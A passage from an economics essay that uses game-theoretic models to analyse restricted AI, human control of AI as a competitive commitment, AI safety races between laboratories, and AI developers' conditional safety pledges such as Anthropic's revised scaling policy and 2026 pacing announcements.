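Selling to customers is often more like the trust game, because the customer pays before the firm delivers. A firm can want a restriction in this setting even if it doesn't value cooperation. If customers can tell which firms can't cheat them, those firms earn €2 per customer and the others earn nothing, so selection favours restricted firms.

Suppose instead that customers can't tell which firms are restricted. Trusting an unknown firm is then worth the €3 only if at least three quarters of firms are restricted. But when more than three quarters are restricted, an unrestricted firm can take the €6 and return nothing, while a restricted firm earns only €2. Unrestricted firms therefore multiply until customers stop trusting anyone. If customers can identify a firm's type more than two thirds of the time, cheating earns less than €2 on average, and restricted firms replace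 unrestricted ones. If customers can identify it only some of the time, but less often than that, both kinds survive, with about three quarters of firms restricted. Frank's *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators* gives a similar explanation of how honest and dishonest people can coexist.

Firms have other ways to win trust, which may make a restricted AI unnecessary. Glaeser and Shleifer list reputation, certification and competition as alternatives to non-profit status. Diamond sellers can operate for profit because the Gemological Institute of America, itself a non-profit, certifies the stones. Many hospitals are non-profits but doctors' practices aren't, since patients can more easily change doctors or get a second opinion. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) adds that lenders such as Compartamos and BancoSol have widened access to capital in developing countries while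 remaining free to distribute their profits.

A good record may reassure AI agents too. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that agents checked a partner less once it had proved reliable over several games, while agents with the same instructions but no memory of those games checked far more. A firm that deals with the same agents repeatedly could therefore win their trust without restricting what its own agent can do. But a partner that has stopped checking is easier to cheat, and a restriction would still protect it if a deal were large enough to make cheating worthwhile.

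If the reasoning about non-profits carries over, a restricted AI will be most valuable to firms whose customers pay in advance, can't verify what they get and can't easily leave. Glaeser and Shleifer explain that non-profits and ordinary companies can coexist when some customers don't care about the quality that non-profit status protects. Restricted and unrestricted AIs might likewise coexist by serving different customers. The restriction's benefits also have to outweigh its drawbacks. According to SIOE, a society for institutional economics, the benefit of a non-profit's weaker incentive to skimp on quality has to outweigh the drawback of its weak incentive to cut costs.

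Firms can also abandon their commitments. Many US non-profit hospitals became for-profit when health insurers reduced their revenues. A firm that uses another company's AI may be unable to remove a restriction the developer built in. Ao and Wu note that OpenAI and Anthropic both have some rules that users can't override, while xAI emphasizes user control more. But the firm can still switch to a different AI, so the restriction protects customers only if switching takes longer than the deal they are making. Similarly, a manager's contract binds only if changing it takes longer than the rival's decision lasts.

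A profit-seeking firm would do better to restrict what its AI can do after a customer has paid, while leaving it free to turn down a bad deal. If the AI can't withhold what a customer has paid for, the firm is in the position of the trustee, and the customer has no way to exploit the restriction. But a firm whose AI has to cooperate with everyone is in the position of Ao and Wu's users, and anyone can take advantage of the firm.

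## Human control as a commitment towards rivals

Like customers, rivals may react when they learn that a firm limits its AI by keeping people in charge of certain decisions. They may expand, hold back or speed up. Human control means that people must approve decisions an AI system could make alone, or can stop or reverse them. This can restrict a firm in several ways.

A retailer might have staff review every order and price that its AI proposes. The reviewers' wages add to the cost of each sale, and the reviews slow the firm's reactions. The firm may forbid the staff to approve certain actions, such as selling below cost. It may also use a weaker AI because the staff couldn't follow a stronger one. Rivals would respond differently to each of these changes, so a claim that human control helps or hurts a firm means little without knowing which of them is involved.

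Applying the models of Vickers, Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas to human control of AI is a new step. The results below for the quantity market and the coffee market follow from those models, but none of these economists reported them.

### Control that makes each sale cost more

In Fershtman and Judd's model, a manager's pay affects output only by changing how the manager sees the firm's costs. Cautious reviewers can affect output in the same way. Suppose that in the quantity example A's reviewers behave as if each unit cost 6 more than it does, which is equivalent to a sales bonus of −6. A makes 16 units instead of 20, B expands to 22, and A's profit falls from 400 to 352. If B had stayed at 20 units, A's profit would have fallen by only 16. B's expansion accounts for the other 32 of the loss.

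If the reviews really cost 6 per unit, A makes the same 16 units but also pays 96 for the reviews, so it earns 256. The table compares this with the coffee example, using a cost of 0.5 per unit.

| Market | What human control does at A | A earns | B earns | Each earned before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Staff act as if a unit cost 6 more | 352 | 484 | 400 |
| Quantities | A unit really costs 6 more | 256 | 484 | 400 |
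| Prices (coffee) | Staff act as if a unit cost 0.5 more | 32.14 | 33.08 | 32 |
| Prices (coffee) | A unit really costs 0.5 more | 28.38 | 33.08 | 32 |

Caution can raise A's profit in the coffee market because B responds to A's higher price by raising its own. But a firm acting alone can gain at most 0.14 on a profit of 32, so any real cost of control above that wipes out the gain. When the cost rises with sales, B's reaction offsets little of it, only a fifteenth for a small cost per unit. In the quantity market, B's reaction adds a third to the cost.

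A limit on capability works in much the same way if the stronger AI would have improved the product. Suppose the stronger AI would make buyers in the quantity market willing to pay 3 more per unit. If both firms adopt it, each earns 441. If only B adopts it, A earns 361, less than the 400 it earned before either firm had the technology. A's product hasn't changed, but B now sells more, which lowers the price A gets.

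The same arithmetic favours human control if the checks improve the product. If A's reviewers catch enough mistakes to make each unit worth 3 more to buyers, A earns 484 before paying the reviewers. About 22 of the extra 84 comes from B cutting its output. A firm should therefore find out whether its checks raise or lower the value of what it sells before considering how rivals will see them.

### Which decisions need approval

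Some forms of human control rule out certain actions. Suppose A's AI may never make more than 16 units. B then makes 22 and A earns 352, the same as with cautious reviewers. But the ceiling protects A better if B's owner can offer a bonus for output. Cautious reviewers cut A's output when B expands, so B's owner would offer a bonus of 16.5 per unit, and A's profit would fall to 173. With the ceiling, A keeps making 16 units unless B makes more than 28, and B's owner does best by offering no bonus.

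The effect of human control also depends on whether people have to approve the firm's expansions or its cutbacks. Suppose A's AI can expand output by itself, but cutting back means closing a production line, which managers take months to approve. Once A is making 30 units, B expects it to stay there, and A earns the Stackelberg leader's profit. Human control makes A a tougher competitor here because it makes A slower to cut output.

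In the coffee market, A would want the opposite rule. If its AI can raise prices freely but needs lengthy approval to cut them, B will believe that a higher price will last.

### When people are slower than a rival's software

A firm whose staff approve prices once a week effectively moves first if its rival's software can reply within the hour. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) models firms that differ in how often they can change prices. The faster firm always chooses its best reply to the slower firm's price. The slower firm expects this, so it has less reason to cut its price, and both firms charge more.

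In their example, each firm's sales equal 1, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. Two equally fast firms charge 1 and earn 1 each. If one can reply halfway through the period, the slower firm earns 1.08 and the faster one 1.21. If the faster firm can reply immediately, the slower firm earns 1.125 and the faster one about 1.56. These gains are larger than in the coffee market because every customer one firm loses goes to the other.

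When both firms are fast, one of them would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become slower. This is the strongest case so far for human approval as a competitive advantage, because approval could be worthwhile even if it cost the firm some of its profit. But when both are slow, a firm would give up as much as 21% to become faster. Becoming slower benefits a firm only if its rival has already automated, and even then the rival gains more than the firm does.

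Brown and MacKay also collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The two fastest retailers changed their prices more often in the three days after a weekly retailer changed a price.

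This fits the theory, although slower retailers might charge more for other reasons, such as having less price-sensitive customers. In Brown and MacKay's fitted model, differences in technology raise average prices by about 5% and profits by about 10% compared with simultaneous pricing. They count managerial and operational constraints as part of a firm's technology. Slowness is a fairly believable commitment because, in their view, a slow retailer would need significant organisational change to match the fastest ones.

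Petrol retailing offers a closer parallel to a rule that slows one firm. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) describes a study by Byrne and colleagues of a retailer that, after a legal settlement, could no longer quickly observe and answer its rivals' prices. The study found that differences in pricing speed raised prices.

A slow firm loses profit, however, because it can't follow changes in demand. In the coffee market, suppose demand is equally likely to be above or below its usual level, and only firms with fast pricing can respond. A swing of 7% either way would cancel the slow firm's advantage. In the quantity market, a slow firm would use its position to expand, which gains it 50 when demand is steady but less than 6 if the market's size varies between 40 and 80, as in the earlier example.

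A firm that leads a rival's software may also attract legal attention. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) discusses a case in which the US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon manipulated other online stores' pricing algorithms into raising prices. In September 2024 Amazon failed to get the claim dismissed. Under the commission's theory, a firm can exploit automated followers, and a slow firm that profits from a rival's automatic replies does a mild version of this.

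### Whether people compete less aggressively than software

In pricing experiments, people often compete more aggressively than algorithms, so human control does not always make a firm more cautious. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared people with self-learning algorithms in the same simulated markets. In markets with two firms, replacing people with algorithms either raised prices or left them unchanged. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

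Letting people override an algorithm doesn't necessarily make them follow it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could either hand pricing over to a collusive algorithm or receive recommendations that they could reject. They used the algorithm more when they could override it. In both cases, prices were lower than when people set every price themselves, so access to a collusive algorithm made the market more competitive.

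*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found the opposite when people chose among ready-made pricing rules. They picked cooperative rules and high starting prices, so the supplier of the rules could raise prices through human oversight. Even so, advanced language models that designed rules on their own reached prices about as high as those in the most effective human treatment. The paper concludes that people could still hold collusive prices down.

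If people undercut more than software does, keeping people in control resembles a small sales bonus in the coffee market. The firm earns more than its rival but less than before, even if human control costs nothing.

A firm that keeps people in charge might also benefit when a rival automates. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, put one algorithm in a laboratory market with two human-run firms. The algorithm followed a version of tit-for-tat, which cooperates as long as the others do. Prices were significantly higher than in markets with only people, but the firm using the algorithm earned significantly less than its rivals, which got most of the benefit from its restraint.

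Most real firms fall somewhere between these cases. Their pricing systems usually aren't fully autonomous, and managers can often adjust or override them, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues note in their work on the online retailer Zalando. A rival that knows only that such a firm "keeps humans in the loop" can't tell whether to expect higher or lower prices.

### Races for a prize

Competing to develop AI differs from competing to sell coffee because the first to succeed may win a large prize, and haste may endanger everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

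Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

If the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win gives the follower the same expected payoff, since a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5 to the follower is also 0.3. If the leader were any safer, the follower would overtake it.

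Armstrong and colleagues didn't consider what happens if one team binds itself in advance, but their model gives an answer.

| Binding commitment | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.6 | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Follower to at least 0.5 | Leader | 0.8 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follower to at least 0.7 | Leader | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
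| Leader to exactly 0.7 | Follower | 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Leader to exactly 1 | Follower | 0.7 | 30% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

A laggard's restraint can therefore slow the leader. The leader reduces its safety only to stay ahead, and a follower that can't reduce its own safety below 0.5 is no longer a threat to a leader at 0.8. The follower also gains, because it would have lost anyway and prefers a safe winner. Committing to a minimum safety level below 0.3 would have no effect.

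A leader that binds itself loses to the follower, and a partial commitment is worse than none. At 0.7, the leader loses the race and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 60%. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found a similar danger in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where states choose either to race or to pause. In the case they call "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

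The laggard's commitment looks so attractive partly because the laggard has no chance of winning in the model. A real laboratory in second place might hope that the leader will stumble, and binding itself would mean giving up some of that hope. It would also need to prove its commitment to the leader while revealing little about its capabilities. In the original model, with two teams, full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the teams learn each other's capabilities.

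### When the leader is deciding whether to wait

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about laggards. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop their AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or "pace" themselves to match the progress of safety research.

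In the equilibrium with pacing, a follower races until it catches up, and the leader may pause or pace while it waits. Once the follower has caught up, both can pace together. The follower encourages the leader's restraint by racing, because the leader is less willing to wait if the wait is longer.

The two models differ in why the leader hurries. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader wants to keep the follower from overtaking it, so it can relax if the follower is weaker. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is deciding whether to give up its lead in exchange for a safer race between equals. A laggard would need to know which of these motivates the leader before it could use its own restraint to influence the leader.

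How much a leader gains by slowing down depends on what its rival does next. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead, at the limit of what is safe. If it paces until the rival catches up and the rival then paces too, both stay safe permanently. But if the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down temporarily, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

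With the profit figures in that example, of these two equilibria only racing can occur when the effective danger is below 0.5 on their scale, and only pacing when it is above 1. Between those values, either can occur. Above 1, human control that slows the leader for a short time benefits it even if its rival never slows down, because a brief period of safety is worth more than the lead it loses.

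### The size of the prize and the number of rivals

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that when one of several evenly matched laboratories binds itself to do less research, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their response depends on the number of laboratories and on how much the prize is worth compared with what a laboratory keeps if it survives without winning. With two laboratories, the other slows down whatever the prize is worth. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory keeps without winning, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times that amount.

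This follows from Gan's formula for the chance of winning. When one laboratory falls back, the others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and become more careful. But an extra month's lead adds most to a laboratory's chance of winning when that chance is near a half. In a race between three or more, each laboratory's chance starts below a half and moves closer to it when a rival falls back, which makes speed more valuable.

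If the rival slows down, a small commitment should benefit the laboratory that makes it, though Gan doesn't draw this conclusion. The laboratory loses little directly, as a firm does when it commits to slightly higher output in the quantity market, and the rival's slowdown reduces the danger and improves the laboratory's odds.

The effect on safety may still be small. In Gan's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories face a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a common rule that serves their joint interest would reduce it to 6%. If only one laboratory follows that rule, the others slow down only partly, and most of the reduction is lost.

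This reasoning assumes that a laboratory increases the danger it faces by moving faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when a laboratory compares going first with going second, so fear of disaster gives nobody a reason to wait. If a laboratory believes its rival will run the same risk regardless, human control seems only to weaken the laboratory's position.

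In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had just done, so restraint might encourage some restraint in return. But if a laboratory's commitment leaves it behind, its staff may press it to abandon the commitment.

The rules of the race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) help explain the temptation. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, and whoever is ahead when the race ends, after nine rounds on average, wins the prize. If one company is bound to be safe throughout, its rival can win with a single unsafe round. That rival then has less need to take risks than it would against an opponent that might also speed up, but the bound company has given up the prize. Each unsafe choice also earns more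 in that round, so the rival might take further risks anyway.

### Giving up the power to intervene

An aggressive commitment made through an AI is weaker if the people in charge can stop the AI from doing something costly. In the quantity market, B doubts A's promise to make 30 units because A could cut back later. If A hands production to a machine that will make 30 units whatever happens, and nobody can reprogram it before B decides, A earns the leader's profit of 450. If A's managers keep an emergency stop that they can use whenever they like, B has no reason to produce less, and A's profit returns to 400.

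B can buy a similar machine. If both firms lock in 30 units without knowing about the other's commitment, they cannot avoid a price of zero. Both would then benefit greatly from an emergency stop, though each had a reason to remove it beforehand.

Software can also commit a firm to punishing its rival. In Brown and MacKay's 2025 model, one firm's algorithm reacts faster than the rival can and follows a rule that the firm rarely changes. The algorithm charges a high price as long as the rival does, and otherwise immediately undercuts the rival. Brown and MacKay call the result "coercive" because the rival raises its price to avoid punishment, even if it cares only about its current profit. They credit Salcedo, Leisten and Levine with earlier work on algorithms that commit a firm without making it faster.

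The table applies their model to the coffee market, with A's profit listed first. It assumes that a fast A can reply instantly and that a fixed rule never changes.

| | A's people can change its pricing at any time | A's pricing rule is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **A is no faster than B** | 32, 32 | 32.14, 33.15 |
| **A replies instantly** | 33.15, 32.14 | 39.33, 32.14 |

In the bottom right, A charges about 5.79 as long as B charges 6.37. B earns 32.14, as much as it could get by choosing any other price and letting A undercut it. A earns more than the 36 it would get from full collusion, and the average price is slightly above the collusive price of 6.

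Once B is charging 6.37, A's people would be tempted to cut A's price to 4.59, which would earn it 42.20. If they are free to do so, B expects the cut and lowers its own price first, and A ends up with 33.15. Keeping human control over its pricing therefore costs A about 6, nearly a fifth of its ordinary profit. Buyers would benefit from a rule that forced A to keep that control.

The coercion can work even if B doesn't understand A's software. Brown and MacKay show that a rival that experiments with its price and keeps the changes that raise its profit can also learn to charge more. The commitment needn't be perfect either, so a firm that occasionally revises its algorithm could still gain. But a manager who can step in when undercutting is profitable would undermine the coercion.

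In a race, the value of giving up control depends on who does it and why the leader is hurrying. A follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium would race until it caught up anyway, so it loses nothing by being unable to slow down before then. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the follower commits irrevocably to taking no safety precautions, the leader has to cut its own safety from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70% and halves the follower's expected payoff from 0.30 to 0.15.

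## Commitments that depend on rivals, and the pledges of AI developers

A firm that commits to holding back loses business to rivals that don't. It can avoid most of that risk by making its commitment conditional on what its rivals commit to. Suppose firm A offers to hold back only if firm B does too. If B refuses, A has given up nothing. If B accepts, both can escape the kind of dilemma that led both owners in the quantity market to pay sales bonuses.

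### A promise with a condition

Suppose each firm in the quantity market can make either 15 or 20 units. The table shows their profits, with A's first.

| | B makes 15 | B makes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes 15** | 450, 450 | 375, 500 |
| **A makes 20** | 500, 375 | 400, 400 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each firm makes 20 units and earns 400, although both would prefer 450. An unconditional promise doesn't help, because if A binds itself to 15 units, B still makes 20 and A earns 375.

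Kalai, Kalai and colleagues solve the same puzzle in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* for a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is aggressive towards everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anybody else. The lawyers know each other's type. Either spouse can also go without a lawyer, and then the other side can't know in advance what that spouse will do.

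Managers in the quantity market can play the same role as the lawyers, with 15 units as the cooperative choice and 20 as the aggressive one. The table shows A's profit for each combination of choices.

| A's owner | B's manager is flexible | B's manager is tough | B has no manager and makes 15 | B has no manager and makes 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires a flexible manager | 450 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
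| Hires a tough manager | 400 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| Has no manager and makes 15 | 375 | 375 | 450 | 375 |
| Has no manager and makes 20 | 400 | 400 | 500 | 400 |

Suppose B has a flexible manager. If A's owner hires one too, both firms make 15 units and A earns 450. If A's owner hires a tough manager instead, hoping for 500, B's manager sees this and makes 20 units, so A earns only 400. A's owner no longer gains by expanding, because B's manager responds to A's choice of manager before either firm produces anything.

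If B has a tough manager, A's flexible manager makes 20 units and A earns 400, the most it can get. Checking the other two columns the same way shows that A never earns less with a flexible manager than with the alternatives, and earns more when B has one too. Both owners therefore have good reason to hire one.

Holding back unconditionally is the worst choice in every column. Even if a firm had publicly bound itself to making 15 units, a rival's flexible manager would still make 20, because such a manager holds back only when the other firm's manager is also flexible.

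Managers' pay can also have this effect. Fershtman and Judd, with the game theorist Ehud Kalai, showed in 1991 that when everyone can see the contracts, any efficient outcome that both owners prefer to ordinary competition can be an equilibrium between their delegates. Suppose each manager receives a fixed sum if the firm earns at least 450, and nothing otherwise. Both managers can collect by making 15 units each. If A's owner switches to a manager who always makes 20, B's manager can't reach 450 with either output, and so loses nothing by making 20 as well. A's profit then falls to 400. The arrangement is fragile because it relies on managers to make the helpful choice when they would be paid the same either way. For example, a manager could also collect by making 20 units against a rival's 15.

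### Promises that contradict each other

Conditional promises, unlike unconditional ones, can be impossible for two firms to keep at the same time. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

The opposite problem arises if two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does. They keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect, so the promises don't determine which outcome occurs.

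Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each side's rule depend on the other side's rule rather than on its final action. A flexible lawyer doesn't have to wait for the other lawyer's move, because the lawyer's response depends on who the other lawyer is, which is already fixed.

Software can follow such a rule exactly. In a 2004 model by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A could submit a program that sets output at 15 units if B's program is identical, and at 20 otherwise. If B submits the same text, both firms earn 450. Comparing texts also avoids the endless loop that could occur if each program ran the other to predict its choice. But A's program would treat B's as different if a single character differed, even if the two programs had the same effect.

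Kalai and colleagues point out that Tennenholtz's equilibria improve on ordinary ones but are not always fully efficient. Their example is two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. If each enters at random with the same probability, they average at most about 2.8 each, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. They could average 5 each if a shared coin toss decided which one entered.

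The two sides' own devices generate the coin flip. Each side submits a number between 0 and 1, and a rule combines the two, for instance by adding them and keeping only the part after the decimal point. If either side picks its number at random, the other can't bias the result.

### Too many outcomes, or only one

With these devices, Kalai and colleagues proved a "commitment folk theorem" for games with two players and a finite number of choices. Every outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium, even though players remain free to make no commitment.

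Conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but the firms still have to agree on terms. In the example, each firm can guarantee itself 400 by making 20 units. Both earning 450 is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both earning 400. A could average 483 while B gets 400 if they agree that both hold back a third of the time and only A expands the rest of the time. B might propose the reverse, and if each insists on its own version, they may be left with 400 each.

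In some games, the outcome stays the same even if the players can hand their decisions to a common intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, show that if the intermediary can organise punishment of anyone who opts out, this is true only of what they call enforcement games.

Suppose two firms each earn 10 if both keep to a standard. If only one departs from it, that firm earns 8 and the other earns 11. If both depart, each earns 5. A firm that keeps to the standard earns at least 10 whatever the other does, and the firms' combined earnings are below 20 unless both keep to it. Under any other plan, at least one firm would therefore earn less than 10 and refuse to take part. The prisoner's dilemma is different because the total is higher when both hold back than when each follows its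 own interest, and a strong enough intermediary can use this to change the outcome.

If the intermediary can't punish anyone, however, it can't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose it offers to have both firms make 15 units. A can opt out, make 20 while B still makes 15, and earn 500. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg found the same for a broad class of two-player contests, which economists use to model research races, among other things. Conditional restraint therefore works only if breaking away triggers a response.

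This kind of cooperation can hurt buyers because it raises the price. Kalai and colleagues mention that if every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, each shop's best policy can be to charge the monopoly price. A company could also propose a cartel by offering to hold back if a competitor does, which creates a legal difficulty for AI developers who want to make that offer for safety reasons.

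### Anthropic's change of policy

In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy with a promise that didn't depend on rivals. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

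Anthropic dropped this promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic accepted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

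An appendix to the policy contains promises that do depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress into one year what would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Whether it will delay its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
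| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

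The promise to match careful competitors comes closest to the flexible manager's rule, but it depends on evidence about what competitors have done, not on a rule they have already adopted. If two developers each made this promise and waited for strong evidence about the other, both could be careful or both could race without breaking the promise.

The promise also depends on every relevant competitor meeting the condition. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, all five would do so only about a third of the time. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement.

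Outsiders are in a worse position. A flexible manager facing tough rivals makes 20 units, just as a tough manager would. Likewise, while its rivals race, a developer that sincerely intends to slow down if they do will look exactly like one that never intends to. Neither the company's defenders nor its critics can tell from its racing whether that intention is sincere.

Anthropic can also change the promises. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that the company created, and Anthropic need only publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. In April 2026 the company gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This is a real check on what Anthropic reports, but the board can still rewrite the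 policy without the trust's consent. A rival has little reason to plan around a promise that the other company can withdraw without advance notice.

Anthropic's leaders have defended the change. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member preferred flexibility to being tied to the mast. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song, and a commitment is meant to restrict later choices in the same way.

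In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now regard all such promises by AI developers as worthless. If they are right, withdrawing the old pledge also weakened the new conditional promises Anthropic made in the same document, because a conditional promise works only if rivals believe it.

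An unconditional pause is the worst choice in the table of managers above, as Anthropic's argument implies. But Anthropic's critics are right that a company was never bound by a pledge it drops because keeping it may soon become expensive.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gave a numerical case against stopping alone. A careful developer might think that the arrival of very powerful AI is 80% likely to go well if the developer stays in the race and 60% likely if it leaves the race to others, in which case stopping looks like a mistake.

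This assumes that the others won't react. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, stopping alone is the better choice when it has more than a 57% chance of persuading the others to slow down. A believable conditional offer would be better than either, since the developer would get 95% if the others accepted and keep 80% if they didn't. The disagreement is largely about whether anyone would believe the offer, and whether a company has to stop first to be taken seriously. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the view that stopping first is necessary. The group wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume slowly if negotiations failed.

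### A pledge that a rival matched

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a new unilateral pledge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps in the plan, common limits among companies in democracies and then a global agreement, depend on other people.

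Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI's chief executive said within a day that his company would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, but his post didn't commit xAI to doing the same.

This is the clearest case among these pledges of a rival changing its stated plans after a competitor bound itself, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so the company might have moved anyway. Admitting evaluators is also a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than delaying the training of its next model. Altman did say that a shift of focus towards safety would have a cost, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), but he thought it was worth it to maintain confidence that American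 companies were developing AI responsibly.

Anthropic gives the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. If its rivals do the same, each company could learn whether the others are keeping their promises. The evaluators matter mainly because they could provide this information, which Anthropic needs for its conditional promises and now lacks.

To go further, the companies would have to discuss their plans, and competition law makes that risky. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let rivals talk about safety. Constantin notes that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004, and that the only safe harbour it has since created for standards agreed between competitors is limited to sustainability.

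### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a more costly step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic had voluntarily delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to work such as alignment.

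Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low.

The two figures measure different things. They differ because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits, so the delay probably helps rivals less than six weeks would suggest.

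Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, estimating that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

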